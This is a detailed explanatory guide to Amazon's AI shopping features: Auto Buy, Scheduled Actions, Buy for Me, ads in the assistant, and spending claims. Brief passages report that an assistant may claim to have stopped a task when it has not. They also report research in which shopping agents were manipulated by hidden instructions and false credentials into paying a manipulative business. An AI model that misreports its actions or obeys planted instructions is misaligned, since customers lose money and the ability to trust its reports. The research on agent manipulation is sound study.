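Accounts differ on whether Amazon holds the parcel during those 24 hours. PYMNTS's *Amazon Gives Alexa 96 Hours to Prove AI Can Sell* suggests that it doesn't, since it says the system can charge the card and ship the item the moment the price hits the target. But when Modern Retail tested Auto Buy, the fine print gave users "24 hours to cancel before it ships". The fine print is better evidence because it is Amazon's own wording on the screen where customers give their approval. If Amazon does wait, a customer who cancels in time may pay nothing, because Amazon generally charges a card only when an order enters the shipping process.

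"Cancel my Auto Buy request" withdraws only an instruction that Amazon has not yet carried out. Once Amazon has placed the order, the customer has to cancel the order itself. Alexa+ accepts "Cancel my order" by voice, but someone with several recent orders should use Your Orders to be sure of canceling the right one. After the 24 hours, the customer usually has to return the item to get the money back.

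### The reported limits

The fullest list of limits comes from Cobalt_Blue_FF's January 2026 post. Volvoikar (2026) confirmed two of these limits in *Alexa for Shopping can now auto-buy items when prices drop*, a week after Alexa for Shopping launched.

| Reported limit | Latest dated report | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prime members only | Volvoikar, May 2026 | Other customers can set alerts but must place the order themselves |
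| Items Fulfilled by Amazon only | Volvoikar, May 2026 | Amazon stores and ships the item, whoever sells it |
| One unit per item | Cobalt_Blue_FF, January 2026 | A customer who wants four bottles of sunscreen gets one |
| One active request per item | Cobalt_Blue_FF, January 2026 | The customer can't add a second request at a lower price |
| 200 active requests | Cobalt_Blue_FF, January 2026 | At an average of $60, the requests could cost $12,000 |
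| Six months' life | Cobalt_Blue_FF, January 2026 | A request made in late June is still active on Black Friday |
| No coupons or promotional discounts | Cobalt_Blue_FF, January 2026 | A $25 coupon on a $170 product doesn't trigger a $150 target |

Amazon's holiday guide and its feature guide, updated on 29 October 2026, describe automatic buying on the default payment method but don't mention these limits or the 24-hour window. Volvoikar cites Amazon's Auto Buy FAQ for the right to cancel. That FAQ is worth checking before relying on a particular limit, such as the six-month expiry, because Amazon could have changed it since January.

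Many blogs repeat the same list, but that adds little support because their wording is similar and Pope, for example, takes the terms from another writer. There are also mistakes, such as Resell Calendar's claim that products from third-party sellers don't qualify. Many independent sellers pay Amazon to store and ship their goods, which makes those goods Fulfilled by Amazon.

It is unclear what counts as a promotional discount. ZonWizard's *Amazon Auto Buy*, written for sellers, says that coupons and flash deals don't trigger an order because the system uses only the base price. This seems to conflict with Amazon's marketing, which recommends Auto Buy for Prime Day and the holiday sales. Most likely, a reduced price on the product page counts, but a coupon that the customer has to select does not. Auto Buy can therefore cost more than buying by hand. If headphones drop to $149 and the page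 also offers a $10 coupon, a customer would pay $149 through Auto Buy but $139 by responding to an alert and selecting the coupon.

A shopper replying to Cobalt_Blue_FF asked whether Auto Buy would buy an item every time its price dropped. The limit of one unit per item suggests that a request ends after its first order. Only Safe Harbor, an anonymous blog, describes Auto Buy as a recurring scheduled purchase, and its author may have confused it with Scheduled Actions, which do recur. Until Amazon clarifies this, it makes sense to check the list of active requests after the first delivery.

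### What a check every 30 minutes can miss

The half-hourly price checks, which Amazon announced in November 2025, miss any price cut that begins and ends between two of them.

If a price drop starts at a random moment and lasts *d* minutes, where *d* is less than 30, the probability that a check falls within it is *d*/30. A drop longer than 30 minutes always includes at least one check.

If Auto Buy checks the price at 9:00, 9:30 and 10:00, it misses a 20-minute drop that starts at 9:05, because the price is back up by 9:25. It catches the drop at 9:30 if the drop starts between 9:10 and 9:30. That is 20 of the 30 possible minutes, so the probability of catching it is 20/30, or about 67%. Auto Buy always catches a 40-minute drop, because the drop lasts longer than the 30 minutes between checks.

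Repeated price drops are less likely to be missed entirely. If a seller runs a 20-minute promotion on three separate days at unrelated times, the chance of missing all three is (1/3)³, or about 4%.

Sources disagree about whether Auto Buy suits scarce products. Resell Calendar recommends it to people who resell Pokémon cards, to catch restocks. Ecommerce Fastlane's *Amazon Auto Buy vs Amazon Bots* (2026) argues that a price trigger is the wrong tool for items that sell out within minutes. The article promotes AmaBot, a rival program that checks every few seconds, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the same formula supports it. If the stock lasts five minutes, a half-hourly check has a 5/30 chance of finding it, or about 17%.

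These figures assume that Amazon places the order as soon as a check finds the right price. EcomCrew and Ecommerce Fastlane instead say that the order goes through within 30 minutes of the price reaching the target. Both can be true, because a check finds a long drop within 30 minutes, and after 15 on average. But if Amazon needs more time after the check, the price could go back up or the item could sell out before the order goes through, and *d*/30 would be too high.

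The interval between checks may also have changed. In its current feature guide, Amazon promises only to "regularly check prices". With hourly checks, the chance of catching a price drop would be one in three if it lasted 20 minutes and two in three, rather than certain, if it lasted 40 minutes.

### How much one sale could cost

With no documented cap on the total, someone with 40 active requests at an average target price of $60 could end up with $2,400 of orders, before sales tax, during a single sale. They would have approved each purchase separately, weeks earlier, on a screen that showed one product and one price. An ordinary cart with the same 40 items would show them the total before they paid.

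All 40 are unlikely to trigger together, but sales make many of them trigger at about the same time. Suppose that in a normal week one of the 40 items reaches its target, which costs the customer $60. If half of them reach their targets on Black Friday, the customer is charged $1,200 in one day, which they could not have predicted from several months with few purchases.

Danny the Deal Guru's *Amazon’s New Auto Buy Feature Automates Your Orders Based on Target Prices* points out that a large charge could come at an inconvenient time, and its author would use the feature for a handful of items at most. A customer with more requests can review them a few days before a big sale, add up the target prices, and turn off Auto Buy for anything they couldn't comfortably pay for that week.

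### How it goes wrong

Modern Retail describes a hypothetical shopper who put garden tools on watch months ago, has mostly forgotten about them and no longer wants them. The shopper would learn of the purchase from a notification or, if they missed it, from the parcel. Requests expire after six months, but one made on 26 June, the last day of Prime Day 2026, would stay active until late December, well past Black Friday. In most cases, the customer has to catch the mistake within 24 hours of the order.

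If the customer buys the headphones in another shop or gets them as a present, Amazon has no way of knowing, so the request stays active and Amazon can buy a duplicate. The request is limited to one unit, and the customer can still cancel within a day, but the surest protection is to delete the request as soon as the item is no longer needed. This applies to purchases on Amazon too, since the published terms don't say whether buying an item manually ends the request for it.

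The seller behind the main buy button can change while an Auto Buy request is waiting. Ecommerce Fastlane presents price as the only trigger for Auto Buy, whereas AmaBot lets its users specify acceptable sellers. The restriction to items Fulfilled by Amazon helps somewhat, because the parcel still comes from Amazon's warehouse, but the customer might not have chosen the new seller. The seller's name should appear in the order details, so a customer who cares about it has to check there before the 24 hours run out.

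An Auto Buy request applies to the exact size and color the customer selected, which should prevent it from ordering a cheaper blue case in place of a black one. This offers little protection if the listing itself changes, for example if a pack of 12 becomes a pack of 10 on the same page. Old models also often get cheaper when their replacements come out, so the price may reach the target because the product is out of date. The order then matches what the customer specified, and only the customer can notice that a better version is available.

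If Amazon places an Auto Buy order at 11:40 p.m. and the customer sees the notification at 7 a.m., they still have 16 hours and 40 minutes to cancel. Missing a notification overnight is therefore rarely a problem, but spending a weekend without phone reception or turning notifications off is. A customer with notifications off who misses a price alert only loses a bargain, but an Auto Buy order presumably goes ahead anyway. No other safeguard covers this case before the item ships. During a sale, checking Your Orders once a day is more reliable than watching for notifications, which can get lost among dozens of others.

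### Is consent given once enough?

Supporters of Auto Buy argue that the customer chose the item, set the most they would pay and ticked a box to authorize the purchase, so if the order matches the request, they got what they asked for. Volvoikar says the feature requires some trust, but "you set the price threshold yourself".

Setting a target price in advance may lead to better decisions. Safe Harbor argues that customers set the limit while they are calm, before a sale tempts them to add other things to the cart. ConsumerAffairs also suggests that price targets can prevent impulse purchases. Requiring a second confirmation would remove much of the benefit of automatic buying, because a customer who was asleep during a 40-minute price drop would miss the deal. Customers who want to decide at the time can set a price alert instead.

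The argument against Auto Buy is that customers agree to a purchase without knowing what their circumstances will be when it happens. By the time the price reaches their target, they may no longer need the item or be able to afford it, or they may be able to get something better for the same money. Auto Buy monitors only the price, and PYMNTS notes that once a shopper has given permission, there is "no additional confirmation required".

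Auto Buy also differs from a price alert in that a customer who doesn't respond to the notification has bought the item. The 24-hour window gives customers a second chance to decide, but only if they notice the notification, and the feature appeals to people because they don't have to keep watch.

The longer a request waits, the less reliable the customer's original consent becomes. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that a customer stops wanting an item. The chance that they still want it is 90% after one month, 73% after three and 53% after six. If the 40 requests above had all waited three months and then triggered in the same sale, about 11 of the orders would be for things the customer no longer wanted, at a cost of roughly $650. The 10% is invented, and the real rate must be much lower for printer paper than for a fashionable jacket, but at any such rate the share of unwanted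 orders grows with the wait.

Low targets make this worse. An item usually takes longer to reach a lower price, so the best bargains tend to be the purchases that users approved longest ago. Careful shoppers are also likely to choose low targets.

One-time consent seems good enough for a cheap item that the customer will certainly use and expects to get within a few weeks, but it is much weaker for a $300 purchase five months later. Safe Harbor is a weak source on how Auto Buy works, but it sensibly suggests using the feature only for items that would be pleasant to receive and no problem if they never came. It therefore rules out electronics, gifts and clothes where the fit matters, though Amazon's own examples include headphones and a T-shirt.

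Amazon could fix most of this by asking after 30 or 60 days whether the customer still wants the item, and pausing the request if they don't answer. Short price drops would still trigger an order overnight, but the customer would have consented recently. Neither Amazon's guides nor the published lists of terms mention such a reminder. Customers can do something similar by setting a monthly calendar reminder to review the list.

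### The doubts of 2025 and what has changed

When Auto Buy appeared in November 2025, the people Modern Retail interviewed had mixed feelings about it. Will Haire, whose agency BellaVix works with about 30 online merchants, said it felt "a bit like handing the casino your credit card", though he thought easier checkout would benefit both Amazon and sellers. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent analyst, doubted that many people would discover a feature hidden inside a chatbot. EMARKETER's *Amazon edges deeper into agentic commerce with Rufus 'Auto Buy' function* made a similar point and added that shoppers would also have to trust the chatbot's accuracy.

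Amazon has since made Auto Buy easier to find. It added the product-page button and promoted automatic buying in its Prime Day guide in June 2026 and its holiday guide in November. One shopper on Slickdeals had predicted in January that the feature wouldn't last, because customers who had set a target would stop browsing and make fewer impulse purchases. Amazon's continued promotion suggests that it disagrees so far. A drawback is that people who would never have found Auto Buy in a chat can now turn it on from a product page without much thought.

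Trust has been slower to change. EMARKETER cited a survey by the consultancy Bain in which only 25% of shoppers trusted retailers' AI tools to handle an entire purchase. Just 7% trusted platforms such as ChatGPT to do so, which gives Amazon a clear advantage. In June 2026, PYMNTS reported that consumers remained more comfortable with AI for recommendations and comparisons than for payments.

A newer worry, raised in Doctor of Credit's *Amazon Launches Auto Buy Feature (Auto Buy When Item Hits Set Price)*, is that a merchant could lower a price in small steps so that each waiting customer buys at the highest price they had agreed to. Suppose ten customers have a target of $165, ten of $150 and ten of $130. A single cut to $130 brings the seller 30 × $130 = $3,900. Lowering the price in steps, with a pause of an hour or so at each target, brings in $1,650 + $1,500 + $1,300 = $4,450, which is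 $550 more.

A seller could do this without seeing anyone's target by lowering the price slowly, although every other shopper would see the lower prices too. Doctor of Credit wants some form of price protection for Auto Buy customers but doesn't give an example of a seller using the tactic. Some commenters on Slickdeals worry more about Amazon, because it learns from each request exactly how much a customer is willing to pay and how long they will wait. They have no evidence that Amazon uses this information to set prices.

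ZonWizard warns sellers that even a brief price cut, including one made by automatic pricing software, could trigger a queue of waiting orders and use up more stock than they planned. It advises them to set minimum prices in that software. If many do, some of the short, deep price drops that Auto Buy customers are waiting for will become rarer.

Haire's concern about handing over the card is harder to assess. Amazon's claim of a 20% average saving doesn't show how many Auto Buy orders customers cancel or return. A high cancellation rate would suggest that many people no longer want the items by the time the price falls to the target, but a low rate would be ambiguous because the customers who didn't cancel would include some who never saw the notification.

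## Scheduling shopping tasks and letting the assistant choose products

A Scheduled Action stops before placing an order, so the customer sees the items before paying for them. Unlike Auto Buy, it lets the customer delegate the choice of product. An Auto Buy request covers one item in one size and color, while a Scheduled Action can be as broad as a monthly request for "healthy kids' snacks".

### Creating, changing and stopping a Scheduled Action

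In its launch announcement, Amazon tells customers to start from the "+" icon in the chat, but they can also ask for what they want.

1. Open a chat with Alexa for Shopping and tap the "+" icon next to the message bar, or type the request straight away.
2. Describe the task, including how often it should run or what should trigger it.
3. Say how it should end: "notify me" or "add it to my cart".
4. Read the reply and correct anything the assistant has misunderstood.
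5. Once the task has run, review the cart and check out.

The third step is easy to skip. Two of Amazon's examples have a clear result. Alerting the customer when a favorite author releases a book can only produce a message, and adding snacks to the cart each month puts them in the cart. "Restock the pet food" could mean either, so a customer who expects the food in the cart but gets a message may not notice until the food runs out.

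Amazon now has a separate feature for news about releases, called "Update Me When". The assistant checks Amazon and the wider web and notifies the customer when, for example, a new Kindle comes out or a band announces a tour, but it adds nothing to the cart. According to Amazon, the customer sets it up by asking in the chat.

Amazon's launch announcement and feature guide both explain how to create a Scheduled Action, but neither explains how to edit or stop one. Users can try asking in the chat, for example "Show my Scheduled Actions", then "Change the snacks to every two months" or "Stop the snacks". Asking for the list again afterwards is a useful check, because a language model can reply that it has stopped something when it hasn't.

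A forgotten action costs nothing by itself, but it can leave items in the cart that the customer later pays for in a hurry. Someone buying a phone charger may not notice two boxes of crackers that were added on the first of the month, and someone who tells an Echo to check out the cart may not look at it at all.

### The sunscreen instruction in four cases

In Amazon's most specific example, the assistant should put a particular sunscreen in the cart if its price drops to $10 and the customer hasn't bought it in the past two months.

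In the invented cases below, the customer last bought the sunscreen on 20 April 2026 and creates the action on 1 June, when the sunscreen costs $14.

| Date | Price | $10 or less? | Two months since the last purchase? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | $12 | No | No | Nothing happens |
| 15 June | $10 | Yes | No | Nothing happens |
| 25 June | $13 | No | Yes | Nothing happens |
| 3 July | $9.80 | Yes | Yes | The assistant adds the sunscreen to the cart |

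The second condition prevents an order on 15 June, when the customer is still using the last bottle. A price alert set at $10 would have sent a message that day, and Auto Buy would have ordered another bottle.

On 3 July the customer has still not bought anything. If they check out that day, they pay $9.80, and the action shouldn't add another bottle before September. If they wait until 6 July to check out and the price has gone back up to $14, they pay $14, because the cart doesn't hold the price.

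The wording doesn't cover every case. Suppose the price falls to $10 on 15 June and is still $10 when the two months are up around 20 June. A system that checks the current price would add the sunscreen, while one that waits for a fall to $10 would not. Amazon doesn't document which method it uses, so "if the price is $10 or less" is safer wording than "if the price drops to $10". It is also unclear what happens if the customer leaves the bottle in the cart without paying. Both conditions are still true, and the action could conceivably add a second bottle, so it is worth checking the quantity before checkout.

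The purchase condition relies on Amazon's records, so a bottle bought at a pharmacy won't count, and presumably neither will one that a partner ordered from a separate account. A larger bottle of the same sunscreen might not count either, since the instruction refers to "this sunscreen".

### Scheduled Actions compared with Subscribe & Save

Scheduled Actions and Subscribe & Save can both restock household goods such as detergent. With a Scheduled Action, nothing ships unless the customer reviews the items and checks out, which Techlicious describes as an extra step compared with a subscription. Subscribe & Save deliveries ship, and Amazon charges for them, even if the customer does nothing.

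Whether that step is worth the trouble depends mostly on how steadily the household uses the product. Suppose a bag of dog food costs $40 and lasts 40 days. The dog eats about nine bags a year, but a monthly subscription delivers 12, so after a year the owner has spent $120 too early on three bags that sit unopened in the garage. With a monthly Scheduled Action, the owner would see the new bag in the cart and remove it if there was still an unopened one at home.

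Subscribe & Save usually comes with a discount. At 5% off, each bag costs $38, so the owner saves $18 on nine bags over the year. That makes subscribing worthwhile if the delivery interval fits, but not if it leads the owner to buy three extra bags.

A subscription suits things that the household uses at a constant rate and would miss badly, such as cat litter or a particular infant formula, because forgetting to check out could leave the household without them. A Scheduled Action is better for products whose price varies a lot, or whose size or type keeps changing. Running out of diapers is unpleasant, but babies outgrow each size within months, so a subscription with a reminder to check the size is probably the better choice.

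The two can also overlap without the customer noticing. Someone who already subscribes to paper towels and then asks the assistant to restock "household items" each month may also find paper towels in the cart. Amazon doesn't mention any check for duplicates.

### Reordering from past purchases

Reordering is less open-ended, because the customer's previous purchases narrow the choice. Amazon suggests requests such as "Reorder the school supplies I purchased last year". The assistant searches past orders, adds the items to the cart, and suggests alternatives if something is unavailable.

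The school supplies also show how repeating an order can fail. Last year's order might include a workbook for a grade the child has finished, or a backpack that is still in good condition. Even if the assistant reproduced the order correctly, the parent would have to remove those items. Replacements need more attention than repeats, since the customer has never chosen them. This matters more for food than for pencils, because a different brand of pie crust might contain an ingredient that someone in the family can't eat.

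Customers can also photograph a handwritten shopping list, which the assistant transcribes and matches to products. "Milk" means whatever the family usually drinks, so the assistant has to work out the fat content, size and brand from earlier orders or guess.

Saying "reorder" may do more on an Echo than in the shopping app. Amazon's Alexa+ help page lists "Reorder [product name]" under a heading about placing orders, while Amazon's pictures of a reorder in the app show a pie crust going into the cart. A customer who has learned in the app that "reorder" only adds items to the cart could therefore place an order by accident on an Echo. "Add it to my cart" is safer in both places, and the voice code gives some protection against accidental orders.

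### Changing subscriptions and deliveries by request

The account actions that Amazon added in October 2026 let customers skip a delivery or change how often deliveries come. They also let customers pause a subscription, according to Sood, and change delivery instructions, according to *Amazon adds over 100 Alexa for Shopping functions* (Walk-Morris, 2026).

Amazon doesn't say which of these take effect at once and which ask the customer first. In its feature guide, Amazon gives the phrases and promises that the changes happen "just by asking", and neither Sood nor Walk-Morris describes a confirmation step. There may be one, but until Amazon documents it, it is prudent to assume that any request that changes something takes effect immediately.

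| Request | What it changes | What a misunderstanding could do |
|---|---|---|
| "What's my gift card balance?" | Nothing | Give a wrong answer |
| "Add all to my baby registry" | A list that other people may buy from | Lead a relative to buy the wrong present |
| "Skip my next Subscribe & Save delivery" | One delivery | Leave the household without a product it needs |
| "Change my delivery to every three months" | Every later delivery and charge | Send too much or too little until someone notices |
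| A change to delivery instructions | Where the driver leaves parcels | Leave a parcel where nobody looks |

Changing the frequency is the riskiest of these, because the mistake repeats. If a customer approves a $40 subscription that arrives every three months, and the assistant later misunderstands a request and switches it to monthly, the yearly cost rises from the $160 the customer approved to $480.

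Amazon's sample phrase refers to "my delivery" without naming a product, which is clear enough if the customer has only one subscription. If the customer has five, the assistant has to ask which one or choose, and it could skip the coffee when the customer meant the vitamins. Naming the product, as in "Change my vitamins to every three months," avoids this. The customer can then ask when the next vitamins will arrive and check the date on the subscription page, because the assistant's summary could differ from the change it made.

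Temporary changes, by contrast, can last longer than intended. Someone going on vacation may ask the assistant to have parcels left with a neighbor and forget to change the instruction back. It helps to ask for an end date and check whether the assistant accepts it.

### When the instruction leaves the product open

When a user says "Add healthy kids' snacks to my cart each month," the assistant has to work out what counts as healthy, how old the children are, how many boxes they need and how much to spend. Two parents could make the same request when one wants fresh fruit and the other wants protein bars.

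Amazon says only that the assistant "handles the product research". The assistant can base its choice on the customer's history and details it remembers about them, as well as listings, reviews and the web.

Amazon hasn't published how much weight it gives each of these. Its launch announcement does include an example of the assistant using a detail from an earlier search. A customer types a dishwasher error code into the search bar without naming the model. The assistant identifies the brand because the customer once used an Echo Show to look for detergent pods for a Bosch dishwasher, and it gives advice for that machine.

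If a parent has mentioned a peanut allergy, the assistant may leave peanut bars out of a snack order without being reminded. But the parent can't tell from the cart whether it did so because of the allergy or by chance, so they still have to check the labels. Past orders are also a weak guide to which snacks to buy, because the assistant may treat candy bought for a birthday party as a regular purchase.

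A more detailed instruction leaves the assistant less to guess. "Each month, add two boxes of nut-free oat bars under $6 a box to my cart" still lets the assistant switch brands when one is expensive, but the parent can check at a glance whether a product meets each requirement. "Healthy" is hard to check, so a parent who cares about sugar could set a limit in grams per bar.

Users can also ask for a notice with three suggestions in the first month, choose one, and then schedule that exact product. This gives up some variety, but it is probably better for food that has to suit a particular child.

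### Advertising in the assistant

Sellers can pay to appear in conversations with the assistant. According to Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026), existing sponsored ad campaigns are automatically eligible to appear in Alexa for Shopping.

Amazon also sells "sponsored prompts", which are suggested questions in search results and on product pages. Tapping one opens a chat with the assistant about that product or brand. The prompt appears because of a seller's ad campaign, though it looks like help with a decision and may well be helpful. Amazon Ads reports that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with a prompt continue the conversation about the brand. It also reports that adding prompts to one type of ad raises conversions by 6%, but doesn't explain how it measured this.

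Amazon Ads says in a later announcement that 7 in 10 customers who buy after clicking a prompt for a brand had not bought from that brand before. This suggests that the prompts can lead people away from their usual choices, though some of those customers would have tried the brand anyway.

When someone asks Alexa+ for recommendations on the Echo Show, they get "a mix of organic and sponsored options", according to Amazon Ads. "Organic" means nobody paid for the placement. In one of Amazon's examples, a customer asks to see mirrorless cameras, a sponsored camera appears among the results, and the customer can tell Alexa to add it to the cart.

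Since 23 June 2026, some ads on the Echo Show have let customers buy through Alexa. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) describes a customer who sees a Papa Johns ad and starts an order. Alexa has the customer's favorite toppings from past conversations, asks whether they want a large pepperoni, and can then place the order. The question gives the customer a chance to respond before Alexa orders, but it also promotes a product. The first partners were Papa Johns and three musicians selling concert tickets.

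Amazon's pages for advertisers describe ads in conversations, search results and product pages. They don't say whether a Scheduled Action, such as the one for monthly snacks, can put a sponsored product in the cart, or how the customer would know. A shopper looking at search results can skip a product with a "Sponsored" label, but a cart shows only what the assistant picked. An ad could have influenced that choice earlier, for example by getting the product onto the list that the assistant chose from, though there is no evidence that this happens.

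Amazon has a reason to put more ads in the assistant. Its advertising revenue grew 22% in the third quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Jassy Bets Big on AI Agents as AWS Surges 22%*, but only 11% in the same quarter of 2026, which Constantin reports was below analysts' forecasts. But customers who keep finding poor products in their carts will stop using Scheduled Actions, and Amazon would lose those sales as well as the ad revenue.

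### Experiments on how AI agents choose

Researchers have tested how AI agents choose products, but the two experiments described here used general-purpose models in simulated markets, not Alexa for Shopping.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop in which an AI agent looked at a page of competing products and bought one. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, which let them measure how position itself affected how often the agents bought a product.

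All the models favored the top row of the page, but they preferred different columns. A seller therefore couldn't find one best spot for every agent, and a customer who switched models could end up with a different product from the same page. The agents were less likely to choose a product with a sponsored label and more likely to choose one that the shop had endorsed. They also preferred lower prices and better ratings, as people do, but the strength of these preferences varied a lot between models.

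The same researchers then had another AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the buying agents. Small changes to the text alone won some products a substantially larger market share. With the snacks, sellers choose whether to call a product "healthy" in its listing, so an agent that gives weight to the word would favor the sellers who use it most freely.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market with 100 agents acting for customers and 300 acting for businesses. The customers' agents had tasks such as ordering a meal, and the restaurants' agents competed for the order by sending offers. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model strongly tended to accept the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Some businesses also tried to manipulate the agents, with methods ranging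 from false credentials to hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attempts, while GPT-4o was among the models that could be tricked into paying the manipulative business.

How much of this applies to Amazon's assistant is unclear. The assistant was using a Claude Sonnet model in late 2025, but Amazon combines that model with its own models, search system and customer records. The models in both experiments are also more than a year old now. Amazon controls the page too, so its system may not present products to the model in a grid. The preference for unsponsored products is the least likely to carry over, because it depended on a label in the agent's input, and Amazon decides what information its assistant receives.

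The tendency to favor early options seems more likely to persist in some form, since any system has to put its candidates in some order. A customer can test for it by asking the assistant for three different snacks, with the price per ounce and the reason for each, and comparing its first pick with the others. The stated reasons may not be why the assistant chose each snack, but the customer can check the prices and ingredients.

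### Do people spend more because of the assistant?

In October 2026, Andy Jassy said that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more per order than those who don't, Constantin reports. The figure was 40% one quarter earlier, according to the trade publication Retail Dive. A year before, Amazon said in its quarterly results that shoppers who used Rufus were 60% more likely to complete a purchase.

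These comparisons are between people who chose to use the assistant and people who didn't. Someone spending $900 on a laptop has more reason to ask questions first than someone buying batteries. If they ask the assistant, the laptop counts as a large order by one of its users, even if they would have bought it anyway.

This effect could produce the whole 50%. Suppose that all orders are either $20 or $80, and that the assistant doesn't change what people buy. If a third of the non-users' orders are large, their average is $40. If two thirds of the users' orders are large, because people use the assistant for bigger purchases, their average is $60, which is 50% more.

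Spending per order can also rise without any increase in total spending. A customer who places 12 orders of $30 in a year spends $360, and so does one who places eight orders of $45. An assistant that fills carts could plausibly cause this kind of shift by encouraging people to combine small orders.

The increase from 40% to 50% in one quarter might mean that the assistant has become better at selling or, equally, that different people are using it, since the number of users also grew.

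The older figure has a similar problem. Jassy, quoted by PYMNTS, applied it to customers who used Rufus "during a shopping trip". A person who asks whether a jacket is machine washable has usually found a jacket they like, so even before asking, they were more likely to buy something on that visit.

Outside data point the same way. Sensor Tower, an app analytics firm, found that shoppers who interacted with Rufus were 2.74 times as likely to buy, and took this as a sign that they had arrived with a strong intention to buy. It also found that conversion rates rose from 26% to 35% in early 2025 while shopping sessions fell, because people who had browsed for gifts in December came back in January with specific needs. This change in intent was apparently enough to raise the rate by about a third. A guest on the podcast Retailgentic put the difference between sessions with and without Rufus at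 about 3.5 times, but warned that many sessions without Rufus were never meant to end in a purchase.

In 2025 Jassy also said that Rufus was on track for more than $10 billion a year in "incremental" sales, meaning sales that wouldn't have happened without it. Fortune (2025) reports that the estimate came from an internal measure called "downstream impact", which tracks a customer's purchases for seven days after they use the chatbot. If someone asks about detergent on Monday and buys some on Thursday, the purchase falls inside that window, but the timing doesn't show whether they would have bought it without Rufus. PPC Land reports a later figure of $12 billion for 2025 and notes that the calculation relies on assumptions.

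A randomized experiment would answer the question. Amazon would offer the assistant to a random half of a large group of customers, hide it from the other half, and compare the average spending of each half over several months. The comparison would have to include customers who were offered the assistant but never used it, since leaving them out would bring back the original problem.

Suppose customers without the assistant spend an average of $100 a month, and those offered it spend $102. If 40% of the second group use it and the offer doesn't affect the rest, the assistant raises spending by $2 ÷ 0.4 = $5 a month per user. Users might average $132 and the others in that group $82, which still averages $102 overall. A comparison like Jassy's would then show users spending 61% more than non-users. The experiment would show that users would have spent $127 without the assistant, so it raised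 their spending by about 4%.

Amazon may well have run such a test, because large online shops do so routinely, but it does not present its published figures as the result of one. To measure whether customers benefit, a good test would also count returns and ask people a month later whether they were glad they bought the item. This would help distinguish an extra $5 a month spent on snacks the children ate from $5 spent on snacks that are still in the cupboard.

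## Buying from other retailers through Amazon

Shop Direct listings appear in Amazon's search results and in the assistant's answers, each with the name of the shop that sells the product. US customers can follow a link and pay on the shop's website or, for some products, use Buy for Me.

When a customer uses the Shop Direct link, Amazon shows a notice that they are leaving its store. As in an ordinary online purchase, the customer then enters a card and an address on the shop's site and sees the final total before paying. Modern Retail (2026) reported in March that Amazon cannot track whether these referrals lead to purchases. The shop's email is therefore the customer's main record of the order.

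Press reports sometimes treat Shop Direct and Buy for Me as one feature. PPC Land (2026), reporting on the May 2026 launch, described Shop Direct as letting the assistant "discover and purchase" products across the web, but only Buy for Me makes purchases.

| | Shop Direct link | Buy for Me |
|---|---|---|
| Who fills in the shop's checkout | The customer | Amazon's AI |
| Where the customer approves the order | On the shop's website | On an Amazon checkout page |
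| Total shown at that point | The shop's final total | An estimate, according to accounts from 2025 |
| Discount codes and loyalty points | Whatever the shop offers | None |
| Items per order | As many as the shop allows | One, according to accounts from 2025 |
| Tracking in Amazon's Your Orders | No | Yes, in a separate tab |
| Who handles delivery, returns and service | The shop | The shop |

### A Buy for Me order, step by step

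Suppose a customer wants a backpack from a brand that doesn't sell on Amazon. Amazon described the steps for such a purchase in April 2025, when Buy for Me was a small test in the app, and described much the same steps in March 2026.

1. The customer searches for the brand, or asks the assistant, and taps the backpack. A product page opens inside Amazon's app, laid out much like the page for an item that Amazon sells.
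2. The customer taps "Buy for Me". This doesn't place an order yet.
3. Amazon opens its own checkout page, with the delivery address, taxes, shipping fees and payment method. The customer checks these and confirms.
4. Amazon's AI goes to the brand's website and fills in the checkout there with the customer's name, address and payment details, which Amazon sends in encrypted form.
5. The brand emails an order confirmation.
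6. The order appears in Your Orders, under the "Buy for Me Orders" tab, where the customer can track it.

The customer approves the spending in the third step and can do little until the fifth. According to EcommerceBytes' *Shoppers Can Use Amazon App to Buy on Brands' Websites*, the technology site TechCrunch was skeptical of the feature when it was new because AI shopping agents often took a long time and got stuck. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but Amazon's descriptions still don't explain what happens if the AI fails halfway through a checkout. Someone who needs the backpack for a trip on Friday should wait for the brand's email before assuming it is on its way.

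Amazon creates a new email address for each order and gives it to the shop in place of the customer's own. A relay forwards messages in both directions, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon’s Shop Direct Expansion Catches Sellers Off Guard*. This keeps the customer's real address off the shop's mailing list, but the order doesn't appear in any account the customer already has with the shop. If the shop's returns page asks for an order number and an email address, the customer will presumably need the generated address, so the confirmation is worth keeping.

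The card details are less private than the email address. PPC Land (2026) wrote in March that Amazon keeps the payment information and processes the transaction itself, but Amazon says the payment details go to the brand's website to complete the checkout. Customers therefore can't rely on Buy for Me to withhold their card number from a shop they don't trust.

### What the customer confirms

Amazon's wording has become bolder since 2025. At first, Amazon stressed that customers controlled the AI and confirmed the order on a checkout page. In March 2026, it wrote that the AI "handles the entire purchase process". In its launch report in May, PPC Land wrote that Buy for Me handles "the entire transaction" with the stored card and address. PPC Land didn't mention a checkout page in that report, so a reader could easily conclude that one tap completes the purchase.

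Customers still confirm a Buy for Me order before the AI places it. According to Amazon's March post, they tap the button and confirm the order details at checkout. *Amazon Shop Direct* (Schock, 2026) summarized a newer Amazon announcement in November and listed the same details for the customer to confirm before the AI buys. The "entire purchase" is the work on the shop's website, which starts after the customer confirms. Buy for Me customers therefore still see an Amazon checkout page, as they did in 2025, with their default card and address initially selected.

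The total on the confirmation page may not be the amount charged. Christoffel's *Amazon’s new ‘Buy for me’ feature is a wild AI innovation* quotes Amazon's 2025 explanation that customers see "an estimated total that includes item price, shipping, and taxes". Customers who went ahead also agreed to pay up to $10 more than the estimate, according to Shapiro's *Amazon Tests AI-Powered 'Buy for Me' to Shop Other Retailers*. ZonWizard's *How Amazon’s Buy for Me Works* gives the same figure. If the actual total exceeds the estimate by more than $10, Amazon has to ask again.

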